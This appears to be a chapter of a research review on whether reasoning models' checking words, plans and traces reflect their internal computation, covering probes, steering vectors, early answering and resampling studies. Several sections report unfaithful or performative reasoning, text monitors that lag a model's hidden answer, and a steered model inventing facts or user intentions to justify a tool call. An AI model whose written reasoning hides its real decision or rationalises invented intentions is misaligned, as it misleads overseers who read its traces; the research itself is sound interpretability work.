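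One annotated trace in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows the same decline. A small Qwen model wrote "Wait" 17 times on a fraction problem. The first two are among tokens that score above average on the paper's measure of productive text, while the ninth and twelfth are in long runs of low-scoring tokens. A single trace scored with a new measure can't show how common this decline is.

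The first word of a trace can matter more than a "Wait" in the middle. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) forced distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to begin with a particular word. "Okay" or "Alright" led to long traces with checks and changes of approach, while "To" led to short, direct ones. The longer traces were more accurate on mathematics benchmarks. They helped most with sums in an unfamiliar base, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12, where forcing a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On simple factual questions, such as naming a country's capital, the long traces did worse than direct ones. The forced word changes the whole style of reasoning, so the gain can't be credited to checks alone, but it would be hard to explain if the text had no effect on what the model computes.

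### Scheduling the markers

A program can also make a marker somewhat more or less likely without banning or forcing it. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first examined a constant penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of words such as "wait" and "but" early in a trace. The paper sorted a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's answers on MATH-500 into Easy, Medium and Hard groups by trace length and number of markers. Without the penalty, the model got 92% of the Easy group right, 71% of the Medium group and 21% of the Hard group. The penalty raised accuracy on the Hard group and lowered it on the other two.

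In one Medium problem about seating people in a circle, the model originally wrote 32 markers and got the answer right. With the penalty, it wrote 11 and got the answer wrong.

The grouping makes this result, which seems to contradict the larger losses on AIME, hard to interpret. The Hard group contains the problems on which these traces ran long and usually failed. On a new attempt, the model would solve some of them by luck, with or without a penalty, and would fail some of the Easy ones. A second unpenalised run would show how much of the change was due to the penalty.

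Fan and colleagues' method raises and lowers the markers' scores in a repeating triangular wave as the trace grows. The idea comes from neural network training, where cycling the size of the update steps can work better than keeping it fixed. They argue that too few markers make a model settle on a poor answer and too many keep it looping. They report that distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were more accurate on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks with this method than with ordinary generation, the constant penalty or budget forcing.

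The schedule depends on position in the trace, so it encourages "wait" whether or not the model has just made a mistake. Any gain would therefore have to come from how much and when the model explores, or from the model's ability to use a well-timed "wait" and ignore a badly timed one.

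## Is there an internal state behind the checking words?

Banning or forcing "Wait" changes the text from outside. Without that intervention, a model writes the word because of its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, has 2,048 activations per token at the output of each of its 28 layers. If its checks respond to errors, these activations should differ between right and wrong results, and the difference should affect both when the model rechecks and what it finds.

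### Reading correctness from the activations

A probe can test whether the difference exists. The simplest kind gives each number in an activation vector h a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers train the probe on labelled activations, adjusting the weights w until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They then test it on new problems.

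Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for five DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" opened a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the candidate answer in each passage and marked it right or wrong. The probe took the last layer's activations at the passage's final token as input. The table shows AUROC scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

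| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The activations clearly carry some information about correctness, and probes trained on one set of school mathematics problems work on another. But probes trained on grade-school arithmetic are close to useless on logic questions. The AIME results are noisy because the test had only 30 problems.

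The probe's probabilities are also fairly reliable on problems like those it was trained on. On MATH, they differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points on average. The gap was 28 points for a probe trained on MATH and tested on AIME.

A probe could score well above chance by detecting only how hard a problem is, because most candidate answers to an easy problem are right and most answers to a very hard one are wrong. These scores therefore don't show that the activations contain information about a particular mistake. Wording is a less likely explanation for the scores. Yuan and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of a trace scored 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the activations.

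### Does the model use this information when it rechecks?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the same Llama model on MATH and ending each trace at the first candidate answer that the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while a probe-based version that used a similar number of tokens reached 87.4%.

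The paper concludes that the models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. In the experiment, the model did keep working after reaching answers that the probe rated as almost certainly right. But a model could recheck doubtful answers much more often than good ones and still recheck too many good ones. A direct test would compare how often the model rechecks answers with high and low probe scores.

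*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examines checks that a prompt requests. Its probe read the activations after the model had answered but before the instruction to verify. Over 7,223 trials, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model later favoured "yes" or "no" as its verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. On this evidence, the verdict was largely in place before the check began, and it was often wrong. The researchers had trained the probe to predict that verdict, so a high correlation is partly to be expected. A check that a model starts by itself might also work differently.

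A model can also hold information about an error internally without it affecting the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score didn't predict whether the error would reach the final answer. Letting the model reason in writing left the probe's AUROC unchanged, while the model's accuracy on problems with planted errors fell to 1.2%. The probe could trigger an external repair, but one such method broke correct traces nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones.

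### How researchers build a steering vector

Steering can show whether the activations cause a behaviour. The usual recipe for the vector needs two sets of activations, D₊ from places where the model shows the behaviour and D₋ from other places or from everywhere. The steering vector is the difference between their averages:

u = (average activation over D₊) − (average activation over D₋)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) just before the model changed its approach and (3, 3) over the whole trace. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to an activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 3), and the network computes the next token from the altered numbers. Subtracting the vector should weaken the behaviour.

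Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this recipe on three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the passages in traces from 500 tasks, ranging from logic to creative problem solving. One label, "backtracking", marked passages where the model changes its approach, so its vector concerns rethinking more than rechecking. Another marked statements of uncertainty. For each label, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages and the token before each one, then subtracted the average over all the text. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the models backtrack and express uncertainty more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect.

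Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the internal state that comes before backtracking. In an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the vector that best induced backtracking came from 8 to 13 tokens before it, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. They then ran the same traces through the base model, Llama before reasoning training, and computed the vector again. The base model's vector pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction) and was about as effective as the first at making the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm". Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

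So the base model already had a usable direction, and reasoning training seems to have linked backtracking to it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found activation patterns for self-reflection in models before reinforcement learning, and used them to increase or reduce reflection.

The direction Ward and colleagues found doesn't just encode the word. When they multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns the network's final activations into token scores, the scores of "wait" and "but" didn't noticeably rise. The direction also isn't a reliable sign of doubt, because it was present through much of the ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and some backtracking happened without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, although much less than the vector did.

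Several internal states may lie behind the same word. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studied the same distilled model and found a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Different features led to different behaviour afterwards, including starting over, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

### Causing the words and causing the check

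If steering produces more backtracking, something in the activations causes the backtracking words. Showing that it also causes checking requires evidence of a change in how many errors the model repairs. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 first answers wrong and repairs 4 of them. If steering doubles the number of sentences like "let me verify" and the model still repairs 4, steering has only added text. If the model now repairs 8 and turns no more right answers into wrong ones than before, the extra checks are affecting its answers.

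Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, and Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", but neither group measured repairs. The critique vector built by Phan and colleagues did change how often models recovered from planted errors, though it helped much less on unaltered problems. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted their probe's "error" direction from the activations, accuracy rose by at most 4%, and a stronger setting lowered it by 6% in a 3-billion-parameter model.

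Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did measure accuracy, for a mixture of two models. A base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the reasoning model's activations select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and the program adds that kind's vector to the base model's activations. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the mixture closes:

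recovery = (mixture − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For one 32-billion-parameter pair on GSM8K, the base model got 69.5% right, the mixture 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the mixture recovered about 94% of the gap. Average recovery was 76% for four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled ones. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones lowered accuracy below the base model's.

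These vectors therefore change both how well a model solves problems and how it writes. But they cover every kind of reasoning step, so the gain can't be credited to checks. The reasoning model also still determines when each vector applies. The mixture recovered almost nothing for the distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues studied, which fits their finding that the backtracking direction had no such effect in its base model.

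### Editing a description of the activations

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) builds a steering vector by editing text. The method uses two helper models trained on Qwen3-1.7B. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns an explanation back into an activation.

In one trace, the model calculated an area of 624 when the problem gave 288, and the next paragraph began with "Wait". The explanation of the activation just before that paragraph described a contradiction and ended with a prediction of a sentence such as "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced only this prediction with one that continued the solution, such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The second helper model converted both versions into activations, and the difference between them was the steering vector. A "doubt edit" works the same way, but the new prediction is a sentence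 such as "Wait, let me double-check that."

Vitenko tested single edits on 200 correct traces. In each trace, he chose two paragraph breaks, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph that began with "Wait". He added a vector once, at low strength, and recorded how often the next paragraph opened with doubt.

| Position of the paragraph break | No vector (%) | Doubt edit (%) | Continue edit (%) | Random vector of equal length (%) |
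|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8 | 35.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5 | 96.7 | 74.2 | 94.1 |

Each edit pushed the next paragraph toward that edit's text, and the random vector had little effect. After the continue edit, about three quarters of the "Wait" paragraphs still opened with doubt, so at this strength the edit weakened the tendency but didn't remove it.

This doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. The rebuilt activations captured about 63% of the variation in activations from web and chat text but only 30% in reasoning traces, and the explanation of the area problem quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace. Vitenko also didn't test whether two handwritten sentences would have given an equally good vector without any explanation of an activation.

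For whole solutions, he averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one trace into a fixed vector. The program adds this vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, whether or not the model is about to express doubt.

| Problems (Qwen3-1.7B) | Accuracy without steering (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 test questions | 90.3 | −0.8 | 45.8 |
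| MATH-500 | 91.2 | −3.1 | 31.3 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0 | −7.0 | 14.1 |

He tested random vectors of the same strength on MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K questions, and they never shortened the traces. A plain instruction to be concise was a stronger baseline, cutting tokens on GSM8K by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. The steering vector also worked on larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters, but they too lost 3 to 6 points on the competition problems.

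Accuracy losses grew with difficulty, from none on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels to 8.2 points on the hardest, as one would expect if the vector suppressed checks that hard problems need. But the vector did more than suppress checks. In a comparison on 150 questions, this vector and an ordinary difference-of-averages vector both removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but this vector shortened the median trace by 55% and the ordinary one by 27%. On the competition problems, it also made the small model switch into Chinese in 37% of traces. Any of these changes could have lowered accuracy.

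Reversing the vector gives a cleaner test of whether the checking words come with actual checks. At a low strength, the reversed vector raised the number of doubt paragraphs per trace from 28.7 to 53.2 and made the traces 35% longer. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.3). The model answers about 55% of these questions correctly without steering, so even a 2.3-point gain would mean that the extra doubt corrected about 5% of the wrong answers, assuming it made no right answers wrong. At four times that strength, more than half the traces hit the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

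### Useful checks and useless ones

Vitenko also looked for an internal state that comes specifically before useful checks. In 1,000 unsteered traces on MATH training problems, he made the model answer immediately before and after each stretch of doubt. Only 1.8% of the stretches turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41%, a right answer stayed right, and in most of the others, a wrong answer stayed wrong.

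A probe on the activations at each paragraph break predicted whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. This suggests that the model's internal state differs before useful checks. Useful checks are so rare, however, that most of the probe's positive predictions would still be false.

He tried to use this signal by not intervening whenever the probe predicted a useful check. The model was no more accurate than when he skipped the same share of paragraph breaks at random, and it saved fewer tokens (20.1% compared with 29.5%). He also built a vector from useless checks only, hoping to preserve the useful ones, but it was nearly identical to a vector built from useful checks (cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99). This could mean that one state produces both kinds of check. The similarity could also come from the method, which inserts the same replacement sentence every time.

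### A check that researchers can trace through the network

The strongest evidence that a particular internal mechanism does the checking comes from a model trained on a single task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on the CountDown game, where players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The trained model writes its attempts in a rigid format. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried several combinations, marked each failure "(not 28)", and marked 40 × 14 ÷ 20 "(this works)".

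With this format, researchers know to look for the check just before the model writes "this" or "not". Probes at that point could distinguish right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it hadn't found, or reject one it had.

Lee, Sun and colleagues then studied how the model compares its answer with the target. The target is in the question, so the model has to look back at it using components called attention heads. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when a correct answer appeared. The researchers switched off these 33 heads in 300 cases that the model had originally solved and verified. The model then almost always marked its correct solutions as failures and kept searching.

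Switching off three of the 33 heads was enough to disable the check. The researchers found these three by ranking all 33 according to how strongly each one's output drives a set of units in later layers that promote words such as "success". Switching off the three also silenced most of those units. Other choices of heads could disable the check too, so these three are a critical part of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

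Here the words "this works" clearly depend on a comparison with the target, and the model stops searching because of the result. But the comparison tests only whether the result matches the target, not whether the arithmetic is right. In the same example, the model calculated 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. It correctly marked the attempt "(not 28)", because neither number is 28, but did not correct the error. A reasoning model checking a proof or a word problem has no target to compare with, and Lee, Sun and colleagues leave open where in the network that kind of check would happen.

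Less specialised models gave less clear results. The base model could play CountDown after seeing five worked examples, and switching off the 33 heads also disabled its checks, but switching off only the three had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened and concentrated a mechanism that already existed. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads to disrupt the check reliably. Even then, the model usually recovered. For example, after marking a correct solution as wrong, it wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

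## Has the model already decided while it is still checking?

The model trained on the CountDown game uses its check to choose between stopping and continuing to search. On ordinary problems, a model may have committed to an answer long before it writes "let me verify", and the check would then be unlikely to change anything. To find when a model commits, researchers interrupt the trace and prompt the model for an answer, or read the answer from its activations while it is still writing.

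### Forcing an answer at every step

The interruption test, called early answering, comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a chain of reasoning after each sentence, showed the model only the text before the cut, and asked for the most likely answer. Once this answer matches the final one and stops changing, the model no longer needs the remaining sentences to reach it.

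In the invented trace about multiples of 6 and 8, the forced answers after each of the nine lines might be 58, 58, 50, 50, 50, 40, 50, 50 and 50. The slip in line 6 changes the answer to 40, line 7 changes it back to 50, and the overlap check in line 8 doesn't change it.

Lanham and colleagues plot how often the forced answer matches the final one at each cut, and measure the area above that curve. An area of 0 means the model gave its final answer from the start. In the invented trace, three of the nine forced answers differ from 50, so the area would be about 0.33.

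The experiment used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant, which predates today's reasoning models, on eight multiple-choice tasks. The assistant's reasoning averaged only four sentences. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
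| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science tasks, which the model mostly got right without reasoning. On LogiQA, it often changed answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so reasoning can affect answers without improving them much. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, accuracy didn't rise on any task, which suggests the gains came from the content of the reasoning rather than the extra computing steps.

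Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may reach the right answer early, keep it, and still use the later steps to check it, so an answer that stops changing doesn't prove that the model doesn't use those steps. Forcing an answer partway through can also miss work the model has begun but not finished, as it did with the base-16 number in the trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

### An answer the text hasn't revealed yet

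*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied early answering and two other methods to partial traces from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. One was a probe that predicted from the activations which of four options the model would finally choose. Probes that used a single token performed near chance, so the researchers used one that learns which earlier tokens to weight. The other was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and named an option if the trace had settled on one.

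As a trace grows, both the probe and the monitor predict the final answer more accurately. Boppana and colleagues call the difference between their rates of improvement performativity. A value near 0 means that each added step improves both predictions by about the same amount. A large value usually means that the activations contained the answer before the text revealed it.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
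|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Forced answers gave the same ordering. The measure doesn't capture a constant lead, so a probe that stayed a fixed distance ahead of the text would score 0. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe stayed somewhat ahead of the text, but it started much lower than on MMLU-Redux and improved gradually.

In one MMLU question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe had more than 90% confidence in option B before DeepSeek-R1's trace began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

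How early a model settles on an answer also depends on its size. In the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. In the full model, with 671 billion, the probe was accurate almost from the start. Lanham and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks studied. A small model may have to work out answers that a large model can recall from memory.

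The probe is also well calibrated, meaning its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. When it is 95% confident, the model should still give a different final answer about one time in 20. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence and used its prediction as the answer. This cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence cut token use by 50% and also kept 97%. The lost 3% includes cases where the later text would have corrected the answer, as well as the probe's own errors.

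### Do written changes of mind match the probe?

Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark each step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. In 215 of the 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability at every step. These traces contained 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 per 100 in the others.

They conclude that written changes of mind are usually genuine, and say that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. That phrase is much too strong for a ratio of about two to one. Where the probe never registered serious doubt, the model still reconsidered at nearly half the rate it did elsewhere. Harder questions alone could also produce the ratio, if they lower the model's confidence and separately prompt more hesitant text.

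A closer test is whether written changes of mind occur near jumps in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues counted a jump when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between two steps, then looked for reconsiderations in the next ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one. They found no such relationship on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, the written change tended to come before the jump, as it would if writing the doubt helped change the answer.

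The patterns changed substantially when the researchers varied the size of the jump or the length of the window, and they conclude that no simple rule connects the two events in time. The two events do coincide in some traces. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to the right answer.

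Written changes of mind are somewhat related to the model's confidence across whole questions, but this study doesn't show that an individual "Wait" marks a change in the answer the model is going to give.

### When researchers select the steps that changed nothing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They studied nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including some ordinary chat models, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. Most traces were short, typically two to eight steps.

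To estimate when a model had committed to an answer, they used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last one. They treated the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. A program then checked whether the text so far contained the correct answer. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

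Li, Yang and colleagues classify most of the disagreements as confabulated steps, in which the answer's probability barely moves while the trace continues. They looked more closely at 314 responses containing 1,704 such steps. The committed answer never changed, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of the steps. They argue that genuine verification would have revised the answer at least occasionally.

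Their definition makes that nearly impossible, because a step counts as confabulated only if the probability changes by less than 0.02. A check that raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.35 to 0.90 would count as genuine verification, but the rule excludes it from the group before the analysis starts. The 100% stability therefore follows largely from the definition. The 90.1% figure adds a little, since 0.001 is a stricter limit than 0.02, but a probability already close to 1 can't rise much.

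The definition also leaves out most of the checks that follow a candidate answer. Only steps where the two indicators disagree can count as confabulated, and the indicators agree when the model is committed and the trace has already stated the correct answer. The committed steps in this group therefore come before the correct answer first appears in the text. They show that the model writes some working after it has committed, but not whether rechecking a written answer has any effect.

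Two other tests in the paper avoid the circularity. When the researchers replaced the text of confabulated steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, within the noise, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step and asking for an answer gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. The replacement test is better evidence that the answer didn't depend on these steps. A random cut will often fall before the model has an answer, so the cutting test mostly confirms that the logit lens can detect when the answer is ready.

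The same study contains evidence that checking can change answers. In a small experiment with 40 questions per benchmark, Li, Yang and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to the end of finished responses and let the models continue. Average accuracy rose by 20.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 9.6 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B.

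The largest gains should be read with caution. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10% to 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. Such a low starting score suggests that many first responses contained no usable answer, and the second pass may simply have supplied the missing answers. The second pass also lowered Llama's score on a set of logic puzzles from 87.5% to 65.0%.

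### Decisions that a probe can read before the trace begins

If a model can commit to a decision early in its trace, it might also do so before the trace starts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with the simple choice of whether to call an external tool. Given a request and a list of tools, a model can call one or reply without calling any, for example because none fits.

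Probes trained on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token predicted each model's eventual decision on two benchmarks. Their AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Prediction got worse about 5% of the way into the trace but was nearly perfect by the end. The probes' predictions before the trace matched those at the end more than 80% of the time.

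The researchers then built a steering vector from the difference between these early activations for requests with and without a tool call. Adding or subtracting it at the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

One user asked Qwen3-4B for the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool could set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering led Qwen3-4B to call a tool it would otherwise not have called. In 53 of them, both judged that the model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

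These results show that the trace can rationalise a decision that something else produced, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally decides before it reasons. The program added the vector both while the model read the prompt and throughout the reasoning, so the vector could also have influenced a decision made during the reasoning. The prompt often makes clear whether a tool fits the request, and a probe could use that to predict the decision even if the model had not yet decided.

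### A likely answer and a settled one

The difference between predicting an answer and having reached it also matters in Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They use resampling to measure each step in mathematics traces by three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The value V of a point in the trace is the share of continuations from there that reach a chosen answer, such as the correct one or the one the model originally gave. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in value that it brings:

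A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

The wording of two checks in one geometry trace gave little indication of whether they would affect the answer. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, but this did not change the chance of reaching its eventual answer, which was correct. Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That check uncovered a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

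In traces from the 1.7-billion-parameter model in its thinking mode, steps that express or manage uncertainty were among the kinds most often consequential when the final answer was right. But consequential steps of any kind were rare, and language models that read the traces couldn't reliably identify them. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that a strong language-model judge also did poorly on traces from five open reasoning models. It was right about whether the answer needed a step at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the models' own activations were right at least 80% of the time.

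Du and colleagues also report that with thinking mode on, 61% of the small model's responses were, at every point, more likely than not to end correctly, up from 24%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

A high value at the start of a trace shows that the model is reliable, not that it has already decided, because each continuation lets the model write out all its remaining reasoning. A model that needs 3,000 tokens of working to solve a problem, but nearly always succeeds, has a high value before the first token. Early answering would give a low value for the same problem, since the model would have to answer without the working. The model may be reliable because of its checks.

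Their figures on wrong answers fit this reading. Only 12.4% of the thinking model's wrong responses were likely from the first step onward to end in the wrong answer they gave. In 59%, that likelihood rose gradually during the trace, so most of these errors developed while the model was writing.

### Could an idle check be a working backup?

Most of these tests classify a step as idle if deleting it doesn't change the answer. But suppose the model in the invented trace had counted the multiples a second time, in blocks of 24, and got 50 again. Deleting either count alone wouldn't change the answer, because the other still gives 50. Both counts would be classified as idle, even if the model had compared them and would have detected a disagreement.

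Zhao and colleagues describe this as the difference between an "and" relation, where the answer needs every step, and an "or" relation, where any one of several steps is enough. Their true-thinking score covers both because it averages the effect of altering a step when the earlier steps are intact and when they are corrupted. Altering a working backup step has a small effect in the first case and a large effect in the second. A step counts as decorative only if both effects are small.

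On AIME problems, steps from the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored an average of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which the model verified its own work scored below 0.005. The share was 21% for Nemotron-1.5B, another small reasoning model.

In one of these decorative checks, the model had found that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches. It wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the value to seven decimal places, which again rounded to 4.14. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the numbers before such checks and forced an answer, the model answered wrongly, although the check contained enough information to give the right answer. These checks therefore failed as backups, and the objection doesn't apply to them. Steering the model to use the decorative checks restored up to 52% of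 the right answers, which suggests that in many cases the model could have used the check but by default didn't.

The objection is correct for other steps. When Zhao and colleagues used only the first difference to choose the functional steps for their steering vector, the vector made the model follow a corrupted step in 10% of cases, compared with 38% when they used both differences. A test that only removes or alters one step at a time therefore misclassifies some steps that the model uses.

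Results from Nikankin and colleagues also point to redundancy. They used only problems that the model couldn't solve without reasoning. They first cut everything after the point where a correct trace was already sufficient for the right answer, including later verification. They then removed steps one after another, keeping each removal only if the model still usually answered correctly and the remaining text was still plausible for the model.

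Removing steps in an order based on the model's internal signals left 18% to 31% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 22% to 33% when the order was random. If each trace had only one sufficient set of steps, any order of removal should leave roughly that set. The differences suggest that many traces contain several overlapping sufficient sets, although some of the variation could come from testing each set with only five sampled answers.

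The true-thinking score probably misses some backups too. To get the score, the model reads a trace full of altered numbers, followed by one sound check, and must answer immediately. If it could keep writing, it might notice the conflict and work out which number was right, as models often do after a planted error. An altered check can also score low because the model recognises the error and disregards it, which would be a sign of careful reading.

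A recheck that agrees with the earlier result also protects less against error than it appears to, because rechecks keep the original approach. A model that repeats the same calculation from the same misreading of the question will get the same wrong answer twice, while a second count by a different method can expose the mistake. Rechecking still gives some protection, since Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer.

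## Does a plan written early govern later steps?

A plan comes before the work it describes, so it has more opportunity to change that work than a recheck, which follows a result. In the invented trace about multiples of 6 and 8, writing the plan in line 2 might make the model more likely to end at 50. A stronger claim is that lines 3 to 5 might carry out the three subgoals because line 2 stated them. The model might also hold an unwritten plan in its activations. Researchers test these possibilities with different methods, and they have much better evidence that plan sentences affect answers than that later steps follow the plan.

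### How much a plan sentence changes the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used their resampling method to compare different kinds of sentence. For line 2 of the invented trace, it would compare 100 continuations that keep the line with 100 that start just before it. To measure similarity, the method uses a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It leaves out continuations from the second group that write much the same plan again, keeping only those whose replacement sentence has a similarity to the original below 0.8, the median for the whole dataset. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

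If P(x) is the share of continuations without the plan that give answer x, and Q(x) is the share with the plan, the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose 90% of the continuations with the plan end at 50 and 10% end at 58, the answer you get by forgetting the overlap. Without the plan, 60% end at 50 and 40% at 58. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be 0 if the plan made no difference. A plan that made the answers worse would also score above 0, so a high score doesn't mean the plan helped.

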